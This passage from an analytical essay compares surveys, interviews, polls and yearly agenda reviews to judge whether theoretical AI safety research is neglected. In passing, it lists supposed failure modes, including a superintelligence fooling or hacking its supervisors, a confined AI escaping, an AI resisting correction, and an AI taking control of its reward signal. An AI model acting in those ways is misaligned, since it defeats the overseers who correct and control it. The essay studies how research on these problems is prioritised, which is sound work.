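The paper's examples of theory at the bottom took the last three places, and all are about the mathematics of machine learning. They are optimisation and loss landscapes, the implicit biases of training algorithms, and double descent, a pattern in which a model's errors fall, rise and then fall again as it gets larger. They belong to the same category, and each has three raters, quite possibly the same three people, so one sceptic could have lowered all three scores. Still, their position is more secure than that of the top area. If one rater had scored optimisation and loss landscapes two points higher on both questions, it would only have risen from 76th to a tie for 73rd.

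This kind of theory is mostly about why neural networks learn as well as they do. Some of it might help with alignment, but a low opinion of double descent is almost no evidence about agent foundations, which includes decision theory and embedded agency. Those two areas came 53rd and 59th, ahead of some very practical work such as reinforcement learning from AI feedback (training models on ratings from other models), which came 69th.

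Even so, O'Brien and colleagues are right that theory scored badly. All six areas in the category for theoretical foundations and provable safety rank in the lower half, from verifiable architectures (45th) to control theory, the mathematics of keeping systems stable (72nd). The people who rated these areas had chosen theory as a field they knew, so if people tend to favour their own field, the scores are too high.

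Theoretical work in other categories ranked higher. Theoretical foundations for evaluation, which includes trying to predict what models can do without relying only on benchmarks, came 24th, with at least 15 raters on each question. Debate came 32nd, with ten raters. The philosophical question of which values AI systems should have, and why, came 37th, although only four people rated it. Raters seem to have favoured theory connected to testing or supervising models over theory about idealised agents.

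Agent foundations and machine-learning theory also got their low scores for different reasons. Raters thought that $10 million could produce progress on double descent (3.33) but that this progress would not matter much (2.00). Decision theory scored higher for importance (3.70) than for tractability (3.20). An average of 3.70 is close to "agree", so these raters leaned towards thinking that solving decision theory would significantly reduce severe harm from AI.

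Decision theory and embedded agency, with an average importance of 3.70, even rated higher than "feature and circuit analysis", the part of interpretability that tries to identify concepts and mechanisms inside a model. Seven people gave feature and circuit analysis an average of 3.43 for importance, and it came 60th overall. This is surprising for one of the best-known kinds of alignment research, but it is weak evidence that experts value agent foundations more, because different people rated the two areas and may have used the scale differently. The seven ratings also varied widely (variance 2.95), so their average has a standard error of about 0.65, more than twice the 0.27 gap between the two areas. Another interpretability area, on checking whether the methods work, came 13th.

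The strongest disagreement in the survey was within theory. Verifiable and robust architectures, meaning AI systems whose design makes it possible to prove things about them, got averages of 3.92 and 3.33 from 12 raters, with variances of 2.63 and 2.97. An even split between 1s and 5s would give a variance of about 4, so many of the raters must have been far from the average. A funder who relied on the average would be acting on a moderate opinion that few of the 12 may hold. Causal incentives is also among the ten areas with the most disagreement.

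### The two-year budget

The tractability question puts slow research at a disadvantage. Suppose an area needs ten years of work before anyone can use the results. A respondent could consider it extremely important and expect it to succeed, but disagree that it would show significant, measurable progress after two years. Progress is especially hard to measure in theoretical research, because it can take years to find out whether a new definition is the crucial step or leads nowhere.

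The sum of money also suits some areas better than others. At an assumed cost of $200,000 per researcher per year, $10 million would employ 25 people for two years. An evaluation team could probably hire them or spend the money on computing, but a theoretical field with only a few dozen experienced researchers would struggle to find and supervise that many newcomers. A respondent who worried about this would give theory a low score for tractability, even if a smaller grant would be very useful.

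O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that their wording "will naturally disadvantage" work unlikely to produce usable results within two years. They defend it as a practical scale for researchers, funders and policymakers who have to decide how to spend money soon. They wanted to measure the value of near-term additions to the field, as opposed to "grand-challenge" bets. This choice is reasonable because respondents asked about tractability without a stated budget or deadline would each assume different ones.

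Omitting tractability altogether also has a drawback. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a Delphi study with 272 participants, a method in which experts answer in rounds and can revise their views. They rated how severe the risks were but not how feasible it would be to reduce them. The paper acknowledges that its priorities therefore reflect perceived danger, not a comparison of costs and benefits.

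The scores also suggest that the two-year budget is not the main reason agent foundations did badly. In a ranking by importance alone, decision theory rises only from 53rd to 51st and embedded agency from 59th to 58th. The importance question was about what would happen if researchers had already solved the problem and developers had put the solution to use, so the budget and the speed and difficulty of the research should not have affected the answers. Eliciting latent knowledge, by contrast, rises from 39th to a tie for 19th, so doubts about what $10 million could do in two years lowered its overall rank considerably.

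To make up for the short horizon, O'Brien and colleagues list nine areas that scored at least 4 for importance but much lower for tractability. The list includes eliciting latent knowledge, as well as iterated distillation and amplification, a proposal for using weaker AI systems to help train stronger ones. Six of the other seven areas are about security, such as controlling access to models. Decision theory and embedded agency did not qualify because they scored below 4 for importance. In the executive summary, O'Brien and colleagues count eight areas instead of nine and say that all of them, including eliciting latent knowledge, probably need larger, multi-year programmes. But in their table of recommended actions, they propose such programmes only for security.

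### From promising to "undercapitalized"

IAPS's *Expert Survey* page advises funders to support dangerous-capability evaluations, scalable oversight tools and multi-agent research, which it calls "currently undercapitalized relative to risk". That is a claim about neglect, but the survey had no question about how much money or labour any area received or should receive. The paper cites IAPS's 2024 review of AI companies' safety publications as related work but does not compare it with the ratings.

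The most direct evidence for the claim comes from the written comments. Of the 31 respondents who prioritised preparing for dangerous capabilities, five said that a lack of funding for top talent was the main obstacle. The other 26 didn't mention this, though they may have agreed. O'Brien and colleagues also list many organisations that already worked on evaluations of dangerous capabilities, including the leading AI companies, the research nonprofits METR and Apollo Research, and government institutes in Britain and the United States. Open Philanthropy had also made $25 million in grants for testing AI agents on realistic tasks. The ratings can't show whether the area was still short of money.

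It isn't even clear that the ratings support the advice on scalable oversight. Debate ranked highest of the five areas in that category, at 32nd, and the other four ranked between 43rd and 69th. IAPS may have been thinking of monitoring AI agents, which ranked fourth but belongs to another category.

IAPS makes a broader argument from the fact that 52 of the 53 respondents rated at least one area 4 or higher on both questions. The paper calls this a strong signal for funders. But respondents rated about ten areas each, all in fields they had chosen. If any given area had a 40 per cent chance of passing, and the ratings were independent, then

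$$1 - 0.6^{10} \approx 0.994$$

so about 99 per cent of respondents would find at least one. Near-unanimity is roughly what one would expect from people with mixed opinions of their own field.

The survey gives some indirect information about neglect, because its tractability question is about an additional $10 million. The effect of a fixed sum depends partly on a field's present size, which 80,000 Hours avoids by measuring solvability as the effect of doubling a field's resources. If a field spends $2 million over two years, the extra $10 million makes it six times as large, whereas a field that spends $200 million grows by 5 per cent. If returns are logarithmic and the two problems are equally hard, the small field would move about 37 times as far towards its goal.

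Respondents who took the question literally should therefore have given small fields a large advantage. Yet embedded agency scored 3.09, barely above "neutral". Perhaps respondents considered the problem very hard, doubted that the field could absorb the money, or thought two years was too short. They may also not have considered the field's current size, since the form did not mention current spending. These explanations have different implications for a funder, but the published scores are not enough to distinguish them.

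Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Priorities*, made neglect an explicit part of the calculation. Their subject is AI security, which overlaps with only part of the 105-area list. At a workshop, 14 experts rated the importance of 68 possible projects, and seven other experts estimated the effort each would take. Two researchers then searched for existing work on each project. The authors combined the results as

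$$\text{cost-effectiveness} = \frac{\text{mean importance}}{\text{mean effort} \times (\text{existing efforts} + 1)}$$

A project that nobody is working on keeps its full score, and one with nine existing efforts gets a tenth of it. This assumes that all the efforts, including the new one, will contribute equally. The assumption is crude, but it means that a crowded project needs a much higher importance score to rank above a neglected one. They also converted the importance ratings from 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 to −10, 0, 1, 10 and 100, to match the descriptions that participants had seen. A top rating is therefore worth ten times as much as the next one down, compared with 1.25 times in the IAPS survey.

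Dividing the IAPS promise scores by existing work in the same way could easily reverse the ranking. The top area's score is 1.9 times that of embedded agency, so embedded agency would overtake it if the top area had about twice as many existing efforts as embedded agency. However, this adjustment would count crowding twice for any respondent who had already allowed for it when rating tractability. Gekker and colleagues avoided that problem by asking about effort separately.

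Formal verification of security properties, a theoretical subject, ranked ninth for importance in their study. It was not among the ten most cost-effective priorities, so experts must have expected it to take a lot of effort, or the researchers must have found a good deal of existing work, or both. The way they counted existing work would also distort the results if someone applied the formula to theory. They left out "conceptual pieces without implementation" because they thought a project should count only if it could make substantial progress. Under that rule, most papers on embedded agency would not count, and the field would look almost empty however many people were working on it.

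## Interviews and polls of senior figures in AI safety

Interviewees can bring up whatever they think matters and explain why, whereas respondents to the IAPS survey could rate only the areas IAPS had listed. *Big Picture AI Safety*, published in May 2024 by the research nonprofit FAR AI, reports 17 interviews with AI safety experts held between March 2023 and February 2024.

### How the interviews worked

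The interviewer looked for senior people with a range of opinions and backgrounds who were easy to track down. All took existential risk from AI at least somewhat seriously. This is a convenience sample, but a much more senior one than AE Studio's. It included Evan Hubinger, first author on the 2019 paper about models that are themselves optimisers, as well as Ajeya Cotra, Neel Nanda and Richard Ngo.

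The interviews were semi-structured, so everyone got roughly the same questions, but the wording changed over time and the conversation could digress. The interviewer asked which research direction or other activity would "reduce existential risk the most", whether the AI safety community had made any big mistakes, what human-level AI would look like, and how the community might prevent a catastrophe. The interviewer deliberately avoided the details of technical concepts, which left interviewees little room to argue for a particular piece of theory.

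The counts are minimums. A count of six means that at least six people favoured an approach and thought it important enough to raise. The other 11 may have disagreed, or the subject may never have come up.

### Which research they favoured

| Direction | What it involves | Interviewees in favour |
|---|---|---|
| Mechanistic interpretability | Reverse-engineering neural networks to see how they work inside | 6 (2 against) |
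| Black-box evaluations | Testing for dangerous properties by studying a model's behaviour | 4 |
| Governance research | Policy research, and technical work that helps policymakers | 4 |
| Control | Stopping an AI from doing harm by means other than changing its goals | 2 |
| Robustness | Making AI systems hard to trick or exploit | 1 |
| Normative competence | Building AI that can infer a society's rules from observation | 1 |

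The order of the top three means little. Even if the 17 had been a random sample, six out of 17 would be consistent with a true share of between 17 and 59 per cent of the field. But the general preference for studying and testing existing models matches what AE Studio and IAPS found with quite different methods.

Agent foundations is missing from the table. The answer closest to theory is singular learning theory, a mathematical account of how neural networks learn, which the interviewer lists as an honourable mention without a count. The question was which direction would help most, so an interviewee who wanted more theory could still have left it out.

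Cotra and Ryan Greenblatt both thought that black-box evaluations should get more work relative to mechanistic interpretability than they did at the time. Cotra argued that evaluations were already making progress and might provide up to 85 per cent of what is needed. Interpretability might provide all of it, but only after breakthroughs that she doubted there was time for. Her argument would probably count even more heavily against agent foundations, which also needs breakthroughs and is further from use.

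Hubinger held almost the opposite view of interpretability. He thought it was the only reliable way to rule out deception, because researchers can change how they train a model without knowing whether the change makes deception more or less likely. Someone with this view should want interpretability research even if progress is slow, since easier methods cannot reliably rule out deception. Many theorists defend agent foundations in much the same way.

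When asked about preventing a catastrophe, some interviewees supported basic research. Eight emphasised technical solutions and seven emphasised regulation, while four thought that anything improving society's understanding of the problem is robustly helpful. Ngo, one of the four, wanted people to study AI values in a "fundamental and universal" way, and said that understanding helps in ways nobody can predict. Although this could serve as a defence of theory, his example of good fundamental work was Epoch AI, which gathers data on trends in AI, and he found some of Open Philanthropy's reports too high-level to be robust.

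### The complaint that the field was too theoretical

Asked about mistakes, nine of the 17 said the field had relied too much on theoretical arguments, the most common answer. Eight thought it too insular and six thought it could communicate better. Five thought the existence of OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind was probably bad, and four complained of too little independent thinking. Three said the field had underrated policy and public outreach, and three objected to campaigning for a pause in AI development.

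The nine mostly discussed the case for worrying about AI made in Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* and in essays by Eliezer Yudkowsky, the co-founder of MIRI. Alex Turner complained that these arguments were long, abstract and full of loose analogies, and that Bostrom and Yudkowsky underestimated how many separate steps had to be true. An argument with ten steps, each 90 per cent likely given the ones before it, has only a 35 per cent chance of being sound.

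Turner's main example was Bostrom's warning against using reinforcement learning to align an AI. Bostrom argued that such training produces a system whose goal is to maximise its reward, so it may take control of the reward signal. Turner replied that some systems might turn out this way, but that nothing about reinforcement learning guarantees it, so people should treat it as an empirical question. This reply is itself useful conceptual research, because it turns a supposed necessity into something researchers can test.

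Jamie Bernardi argued that early theorists had expected the wrong kind of AI. They pictured an ideal reasoner that updates its beliefs perfectly and maximises a reward, whereas language models get most of their ability from enormous amounts of data. If a language model seeks power, it may have learned to do so from human writing. This description fit the models of the time, but by early 2026 senior people in the field were arguing about worrying behaviour in models trained with reinforcement learning, so the older picture may have regained some relevance.

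Only four interviewees extended the complaint to the field's research. Two criticised MIRI for relying on idealised models of agency such as AIXI, a mathematical description of a perfect agent with unlimited computing power. Adrià Garriga-Alonso doubted that several current programmes would help with safety: infra-Bayesianism (a theory of how agents should reason about a world too complex for their hypotheses to describe), parts of singular learning theory, and the theorist John Wentworth's work. He expected them to end up like earlier, purely theoretical projects.

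According to *Big Picture AI Safety*, this was mainly a complaint about past research, and interviewees were generally happier with the amount of empirical work by the time they were interviewed. The figure of nine therefore greatly overstates how many said theory was getting too much effort. At most four said so, whether about past or current research. A complaint about research in 2016 also gives little reason to move a theorist to other work in 2024.

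Hubinger defended MIRI's record by arguing that theory was the best anyone could do when MIRI did much of its theoretical work, because there were no capable general-purpose models to experiment on. A commenter on the interviews answered that some experiments had been possible earlier. For instance, FAR AI's research on defeating strong Go programs could have started soon after the program Leela Zero came out in 2017, and so could interpretability work on narrow models. These are good examples, though it is hard to know how much such experiments would have revealed about more general systems.

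Hubinger's defence offers little support for theoretical work today, because he went on to say that "the best work to do is all empirical" now that models are so much better. He disagreed with the critics about history, but he was, if anything, firmer than most of them about what further work should be done now.

Adam Gleave came closer to defending theoretical work today. He found long, abstract investigations unconvincing, but warned that the field could go too far in the other direction. Elsewhere in the interview, he said the value of AI safety lies in scanning the horizon and noticing problems that others miss "because the empirical evidence isn't staring them in the face". Finding a problem before there is evidence of it takes conceptual research, even if experiments are later needed to show that the problem is real.

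The interviewer approached several MIRI staff, but nobody from MIRI or with similar views gave an interview. The interviewer calls this "especially problematic" because so many people criticised MIRI. Adding three interviewees who rejected the complaint would only have changed the count from nine out of 17 to nine out of 20, so the missing interviews probably didn't distort it much. However, the report lacks the case for theory from the people who know it best, including their answer to Hubinger's point that better models have made theory less useful.

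Cotra also criticized MIRI for keeping too many results secret. MIRI worried that publishing would help companies build more capable AI and attract investment. Cotra took the secrecy as a sign of weak results, since hidden work gets little outside criticism and researchers are more tempted to share impressive findings. She may be right, but people outside MIRI could not rate its unpublished research.

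Gillian Hadfield's complaint about insularity is closer to a claim of neglect. She said that many AI safety researchers misunderstand norms and values because they don't consult social scientists. They tend to assume that "human values" form a list that everyone could agree on, whereas social scientists see norms as patterns that emerge from how people treat one another. The gap she identified is conceptual, although her own project at the time consisted of experiments with several AI agents. Respondents to AE Studio's questionnaire also wanted the field to draw on more disciplines.

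### Gaps named in 2023

Justen, Base and Li polled AI safety experts before the Meta Coordination Forum of 2023, a meeting for people who run effective altruist organisations. They wrote to 54 people at places that included OpenAI, DeepMind, Redwood Research and, this time, MIRI. Nineteen replied, of whom eight did only technical work, eight did only governance work and three did both. The results don't show which organisations the 19 came from. Justen and colleagues suggest reading the answers as the opinions of experts whom experienced staff at the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) know well.

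Most of the poll was about recruitment and relations between AI safety and effective altruism. When asked about marginal outreach, respondents most wanted more information security experts, followed by academics in machine learning or computer science and promising doctoral students in machine learning. Governance specialists were slightly less keen than technical specialists on recruiting academic philosophers, but opinions about philosophers varied so widely that the difference may not be meaningful.

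The organisers also asked respondents to write what the field needed and what was going badly. Several of the technical gaps they named were empirical, such as too little capacity for evaluations and too few demonstrations of alignment failures. Others were at least partly conceptual. Respondents wanted clearer explanations of how a research direction would reduce existential risk and better models of how goals emerge in trained systems, the subject of Hubinger's 2019 paper. They also complained that there was no framework for assessing alignment plans.

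These answers are some of the better evidence that senior people saw gaps in conceptual research, because nobody prompted them with a list. But Justen and colleagues compare the answers to a brainstorm. They give no counts, and respondents did not rate each other's ideas, so each gap may have had only one supporter. Some respondents also named the amount of unhelpful research as a problem, and some thought that contact with effective altruism can steer promising researchers into abstract or unproductive work. A few people in the FAR AI interviews thought that the field spends too much time on theories of impact, whereas some respondents here wanted more of them.

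### The 2026 summit poll

In February 2026 CEA polled people about to attend its Summit on Existential Security, a small event for leaders working on existential risk. The published results cover only the 59 who agreed to make their answers public, and the organisers acknowledge that this adds further bias. The median respondent put the chance of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 at 25 per cent, and gave AGI an even chance of arriving by 2033.

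The organisers asked respondents whether, "on the current margin", the community working on existential risk should put more or fewer resources into each of several risks, on a scale from −2 ("much less") to +2 ("much more"). Takeover by people using AI, for example to set up a permanent authoritarian state, scored +0.78, and 43 of the 59 respondents wanted more resources put into it. Work on making the long-term future better, beyond avoiding disaster, scored +0.51. Takeover by misaligned AI, the risk that most alignment research is meant to reduce, scored −0.14.

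The last score, −0.14, is close to zero. If the answers had a standard deviation of about 1, the standard error with 59 people would be 0.13, which would put the score barely more than one standard error below "no change". The score also averages opposing views, since respondents who expected AGI by 2032 leaned towards more resources for misaligned AI and those who expected it later leaned substantially towards fewer.

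This split could be bad for theoretical research. People who expect AGI soon want more work on misalignment, but they have the strongest reason to prefer work that produces results quickly. People who expect it later should be more patient with theory, but they want less spent on misalignment overall. Nobody can confirm this from the published results, because respondents did not say what kind of work they had in mind.

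In a second question, respondents chose up to three of 14 fields as the most important to direct "significantly more resources" to. Advocacy, policy and governance, corporate advocacy, and relations between China and the United States ranked highest. Technical AI safety research ranked tenth, chosen by only 15 per cent of the 58 people who answered, or about nine. If everyone had picked three fields at random, an average of 21 per cent would have chosen each field.

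This is fairly good evidence that these respondents did not consider technical research as a whole among the most neglected parts of the field. It is weaker evidence that they thought it had too much money, because a respondent who wanted technical research to grow modestly could easily have given all three votes to fields that were further behind. The question was also about one community's resources, and AI companies pay for a lot of technical research themselves. One respondent used similar reasoning about AI-enabled bioterrorism, saying the community should spend less on it because national security agencies were likely to deal with it.

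The organisers did not separate conceptual from empirical research, so the results contain no figure for theory. The figure for technical research is not a substitute, because a respondent could vote for less technical research and still consider theory neglected. For example, a respondent might think that technical research receives 40 per cent of the community's resources and that theory, which is part of it, receives 4 per cent of the total, but prefer 30 per cent for technical research and 6 per cent for theory.

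Some attendees pointed to conceptual gaps in comments and in memos written for the summit. In several memos, attendees argued that companies are now shaping the character and identity of their AI systems, mostly without much reflection, and that the subject gets too little attention. One respondent wanted more work on digital sentience because it seemed the "most confused outstanding space". Both subjects need conceptual research, although neither is part of agent foundations. Attendees also broadly agreed in their memos that the field is short of talent, not funding, but the poll asked only about "resources".

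### The dispute over the summit poll

A commenter named Jan objected that the organisers had mostly invited people who shared the views of one cluster within effective altruism and AI safety, which he identified with two shared offices, Constellation and Trajan House. He guessed that this cluster represents perhaps 30 per cent of thinking about existential risk and AI safety. The reading list also included memos by prominent people, several of which promoted human takeover as a priority. In Jan's view, this amounted to inviting people who already leaned one way, having them read the case for that view, and then reporting that leaders agreed with it.

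OllieRodriguez, the organiser who ran the survey, had also worked on the 2023 poll, under the name Ollie Base. He thought the description of who attended was fair for an event about existential risk, and agreed that some people had answered after reading the memos. But the organisers soon began ranking memos by attendees' votes. Memos in favour of more work on risks from aligned AI did very well, while some of the organisers' original picks did worse. He thought many attendees had probably answered before reading anything, though he did not have the full data. The organisers could test this by comparing early responses with late ones.

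Jan's second objection, which matters more for the score of −0.14, was that the marginal question was ambiguous. Some respondents may have assumed that the total could grow and voted for more of almost everything. Others may have assumed a fixed total, so that voting for more of one thing meant voting for less of another. If half the respondents assumed the total could grow and gave misaligned AI an average of +0.5, the other half would have to average −0.78 to produce the published score. The negative result could then come largely from people who assumed a fixed total, including some who would gladly spend more on misalignment if the total grew. OllieRodriguez did not address this point in his reply.

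Richard Ngo said that at least five other groups care about existential risk. He listed those around MIRI, Pause AI, academic machine learning and Anthropic, and a looser group, including Jan and himself, that studies interactions among many agents and the politics of AI. An attendee replied that about two and a half of the five had been decently represented. Ngo was more worried that the poll averaged the opinions of a few real thought leaders with those of many other people. He suggested checking whether the organisers had invited the biggest critics of the consensus from each group, such as Yudkowsky and Oliver Habryka from MIRI's. He guessed that the summit would do moderately well on this test, but did not know exactly who had been invited.

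## Yearly reviews of active research agendas

Since 2023 a small team has published a yearly list of active research agendas. The list shows what work is in the field, while polls and interviews show what people think of it. In *Shallow review of live agendas in alignment & safety* (2023), Gavin Leech explained that nobody can improve an allocation of resources without knowing what it currently is, a reason that applies directly to neglect. Leech added that the list was not mainly meant to direct donations.

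The later editions are *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2024* (2024) and Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025). Both came out in December, and Coefficient Giving funded the 2025 edition. A 2026 edition on the same schedule would appear at the end of the year, but one team member has said they might replace the yearly list with a continuously updated one.

The reviews are "shallow" because the editors are not specialists in most of the agendas and spend little time on each, about one hour per entry in 2024 and two in 2025. The roughly 70 agendas of 2025 therefore took about 140 hours, or three and a half weeks of full-time work for one person.

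### How the editors compile a review

The 2025 edition covers work published between 30 November 2024 and 30 November 2025, with a few exceptions. According to Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety's *Methodology*, the editors collected every arXiv preprint with "AI alignment", "AI safety" or "steerability" in its title or abstract, and every paper by about 120 safety researchers. They added all posts on the Alignment Forum, all LessWrong posts about AI, other people's reading lists, conference pages and a year of Twitter posts.

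They then drafted a set of categories, starting from the previous year's. A language model filtered the links for relevance and assigned them to agendas, but it systematically missed things, so the editors went through the filtered links again by hand. They also asked a model to improve the categories, but were unimpressed by the results. They divided the agendas among themselves, and for most of those that seemed to have published nothing, they asked the people involved whether the review had missed anything. Ten friends in AI safety reviewed the roughly 80-page draft, and the editors then asked 50 technical researchers to check the parts they knew best.

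Each entry has a summary, an explanation of how success would help, the names of some people involved, funders, published criticisms, a list of outputs and usually an estimate of how many people work on the agenda. The editors also guess which problems the agenda would help with if it succeeded, how hard a version of the alignment problem it is meant for, and whether the work is mainly engineering, the study of behaviour, the study of a model's internal algorithms, or mathematics and philosophy.

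The information listed for each agenda changes from year to year, which limits comparisons. In 2023 Leech included five criteria from Yudkowsky, such as operational security and commitment to the common good, but left them unscored as a reminder of how little people in the field know about each other. In 2024 the editors dropped these criteria and began listing publicly announced funding, but they stopped giving funding figures in 2025.

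Using language models caused errors in at least one entry. A commenter from AE Studio pointed out that the 2025 entry on its "neglected approaches" programme listed three papers with the right links but invented titles, and a critique that did not exist. The commenter suspected a language model and wondered how many other entries had the same problem. The editors had said that they gave models only one simple task at a time and watched the results closely. Because the three links were real, the number of outputs in the entry was still correct, but the entry would have misled readers about what AE Studio had published and what critics had said about it.

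### Counting agendas per problem

One could look for neglected problems by counting the agendas that address each one. Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety's *Orthodox Problems* (2025) gives these counts for 13 problems from a 2023 list by David "davidad" Dalrymple, who researches provably safe AI. The website calls the problems "noncanonical" and says each belongs to one particular view of the field. The last column below is based on the 2024 edition's remarks about which problems were largely outside its scope.

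| Problem | Agendas in 2025 | In scope? |
|---|---|---|
| Goals learned in training may not carry over to new situations | 29 | Yes |
| A superintelligence could fool its human supervisors | 26 | Yes |
| Human values are fragile and hard to specify | 24 | Yes |
| A superintelligence could hack the software that supervises it | 13 | Yes |
| Advanced AIs will tend to seek resources and protect themselves, whatever their goals | 8 | Yes |
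| A confined AI might escape | 8 | Yes |
| An AI pursuing a goal has reasons to resist correction | 6 | Yes |
| The steps that prevent a catastrophe should be fair | 4 | Largely not |
| People may be unable to negotiate with a superintelligence as equals | 3 | Yes |
| AI with a humanlike mind is not necessarily safe | 3 | Yes |
| Someone else may deploy an unsafe superintelligence first | 3 | Largely not |
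| Preventing a catastrophe may itself take dangerous capabilities | 1 | Largely not |
| The plans needed may be too complex for people to check | 0 | Largely not |

The zero is one of the table's least informative figures about neglect. The editors wrote in 2024 that this problem was outside the review's scope, and that any figures for the three other problems marked "largely not" would have large errors. Researchers in governance or strategy may be working on all four.

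Corrigibility, or an AI's acceptance of correction, is in scope and has six agendas, against 24 for specifying values. It would be natural to conclude that corrigibility gets a quarter of the effort. To measure effort, though, one would need the staff of each agenda, *F*, and the share of their time, *s*, that goes to the problem:

$$\text{effort on a problem} = \sum_{\text{agendas}} s \times F$$

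Counting agendas treats every *F* and every *s* as 1. The learning-theoretic agenda, for instance, has about three full-time people trying to build a mathematical theory of agents that covers both humans and AIs, and it adds one to the count for each of three problems, including the specification of values. In 2024 the editors assigned no problem to capability evaluations, which more than 100 people work on, because they considered evaluations "a barometer for risk". They also assigned none to iterative alignment, the routine work of adjusting models by training on their outputs, which employs more people than any other agenda on the list. They thought this approach implied doubt about the whole framing.

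The 13 counts add up to 128, so the average agenda has nearly two labels. Each label is a guess about what an agenda would help with if it succeeded. For example, activation engineering, which steers a model's outputs by changing its internal state, counts towards specifying values even though the people who use it may spend little time studying what human values are.

Of the six agendas labelled as helping with corrigibility in the 2025 edition, only two are mainly about it. The others are agent foundations, tiling agents (the study of agents that keep their goals when they modify themselves) and two agendas on aligning AI with human institutions and groups. In the 2024 edition, four agendas had the corrigibility label, and one more was labelled as helping with "most" problems. Only behaviour alignment theory, which tries to prove what powerful agents will do and how to change it, has the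 corrigibility label in both years. The increase from four to six came almost entirely from different agendas, new headings and new guesses about which problems each agenda helps with.

Researchers sometimes correct the editors' guesses about their agendas. In 2024 Alex Altair, who runs a small agent foundations group called Dovetail, told the editors that they had listed his agenda under the wrong problem, put it in the wrong difficulty category and described its staff too vaguely. They accepted the changes. If a problem has only three agendas, a correction that moves one of them to another problem would reduce the count by a third.

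### Counting outputs

The 2025 edition has similar numbers of agendas under theory (nine) and evaluations (12), but Arb Research counts 65 outputs in the theory entries and 183 in the evaluation entries. The output counts are better evidence of relative size and suggest that theory is the smaller area, though the lists are too untidy for the ratio to be reliable.

Among the 57 outputs under red-teaming (attacking models to find their weaknesses), a paper on AI agents as insider threats and an auditing tool each appear twice. One of the 34 outputs under capability evaluations is a funder's request for proposals. A paper on using debate to argue that a system is safe appears under three agendas, one of them theoretical.

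Even with clean lists, more outputs would not mean more progress. In 2024 Max Harms published CAST, a proposal to make corrigibility an AI's only goal. His contribution to the 2025 list is *Serious Flaws in CAST*. Finding those flaws may well be the more useful result, but counting the two papers together would suggest that both had advanced the proposal. Similarly, the list for another theoretical agenda, which tries to explain mathematically how neural networks behave, includes a post about the obstacles it faces.

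One commenter told the editors not to publish the 2024 review, arguing that its length fools people into thinking there has been a lot of progress. The editors disagreed, but warned readers that "activity is not the same as progress".

The editors also say that they mostly capture "legible work on legible problems", meaning work that someone can already write a paper about. They leave out private documents and chat servers. This probably hurts coverage of early theoretical work most, since a theorist may spend a year looking for the right definition and have nothing to post. But the editors also read every Alignment Forum post, which helps coverage of theory because theorists often publish there instead of at conferences. It is hard to say which effect is larger.

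The totals can't show the field's growth either. The review had about 200 links in 2023, 300 in 2024 and 800 in 2025. The editors estimate that the field grows by about 20 per cent a year, which would have raised the total from 300 to 360 in 2025. Most of the other 440 links must come from what they call looking harder.

### Theory in the three editions

The number of entries under "Theory" fell from 18 in 2023 to 14 in 2024 and nine in 2025. Following individual agendas shows that this drop does not mean half of all theoretical agendas closed in two years.

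| Agenda | Aim | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learning-theoretic agenda | A mathematical theory of agents | Theory | Theory | Theory |
| Natural abstractions | Find out whether different minds learn the same concepts | Theory | Theory | Theory |
| Heuristic explanations | Explain a network formally, to predict rare failures | Theory, with eliciting latent knowledge | Theory | Theory |
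| Dovetail's agent foundations | Define agency and related ideas mathematically | No entry | Theory | Theory, in a broader entry |
| Guaranteed safe AI | Let an AI act only when it can prove that the action is safe | Theory, as two entries | Control | Safety by construction |
| Hierarchical agency | Model agents that consist of smaller agents | Theory | Theory | Multi-agent |
| Game theory for AI | Make AIs cooperate with people and each other | Theory | Theory | Multi-agent |
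| Shard theory | Model an agent as many competing influences | Theory | Theory | No entry |
| Question-answer counterfactual intervals | Give an AI a fully formal goal that it works out for itself | Theory | Theory | No entry |
| Asymptotic guarantees | Prove that a safety method works given enough resources | No entry | No entry | Theory |

Six entries left the theory section in 2024, but three of them only moved to other headings. The editors merged two programmes on provably safe AI and put them under the heading "control", and they moved the company Conjecture's plan for AI that imitates human reasoning to a new heading, "safety by design". The other three were projects of one or two people each. A postmortem of one was already out when the 2023 edition appeared.

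In 2025 the theory heading lost nine entries and gained four, which cut its total from 14 to 9. Four of the removed entries have successors under a new heading, "multi-agent first", which covers AIs that interact with each other and with institutions. Five of the six agendas there are mainly about theory or values rather than tools. Counting those five under theory, where their predecessors were, brings the total back to 14, so the apparent fall of more than a third comes from the change in headings.

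Five of the eight people listed under agent foundations in 2025 had been listed under Dovetail in 2024, and a sixth under natural abstractions, so the agenda is less new than it looks. Altair had appeared in 2023 under a third name, "understanding optimisation". The editors say they now organise agendas less by "charisma" and more by type of solution, which would explain why groups that had separate entries now share one.

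The top-level headings also changed. Until 2024 the main division was between understanding models and controlling them. In 2025 it became "black-box" work, which uses a model's inputs and outputs, and "white-box" work, which looks inside. The editors also gave evaluations their own section because there were so many. Headings like these could change even if researchers kept doing the same work. Repeating AE Studio's promise ratings with the new headings would not give comparable answers, because the highest-rated group in 2024 combined evaluations with interpretability. Respondents also rated provably safe systems as part of theory, and the editors have since moved them elsewhere.

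Some differences between the 2024 and 2025 editions reflect real changes in the research. The 2024 edition described shard theory as "now more of an empirical ML agenda", and one of its methods, which confines what a model learns to particular parts of the network, appears in 2025 under techniques for removing dangerous knowledge. So at least some of its researchers have moved from theory to experiment. Britain's AI Security Institute moved toward theory. The 2024 edition described its work as the study of model behaviour, and in 2025 it was both funding and staffing the new agenda on asymptotic guarantees. The disappearance of question-answer counterfactual intervals also seems real, since nothing in the 2025 list resembles that agenda.

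### Missing and inactive agendas

An agenda's disappearance may be a sign of neglect, if people stopped working on it for lack of money or colleagues. The agenda may also have failed, succeeded or changed its name. The editors keep a "graveyard" of inactive agendas, but they rarely explain why an agenda became inactive.

*Appendices to the live agendas*, a companion to the 2023 edition, lists agendas that were no longer considered live, for several different reasons. It includes debate because that agenda was "now called" something else, but by 2025 debate had an entry under its old name again, with six outputs. It also includes logical inductors, which come from the 2016 paper by Garrabrant and colleagues on logical uncertainty. That paper largely achieved its aim, so the lack of further work could mean that the problem is finished, that the result turned out not to help with alignment,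 or, in the only case that would count as neglect, that a promising line of work has no one to continue it.

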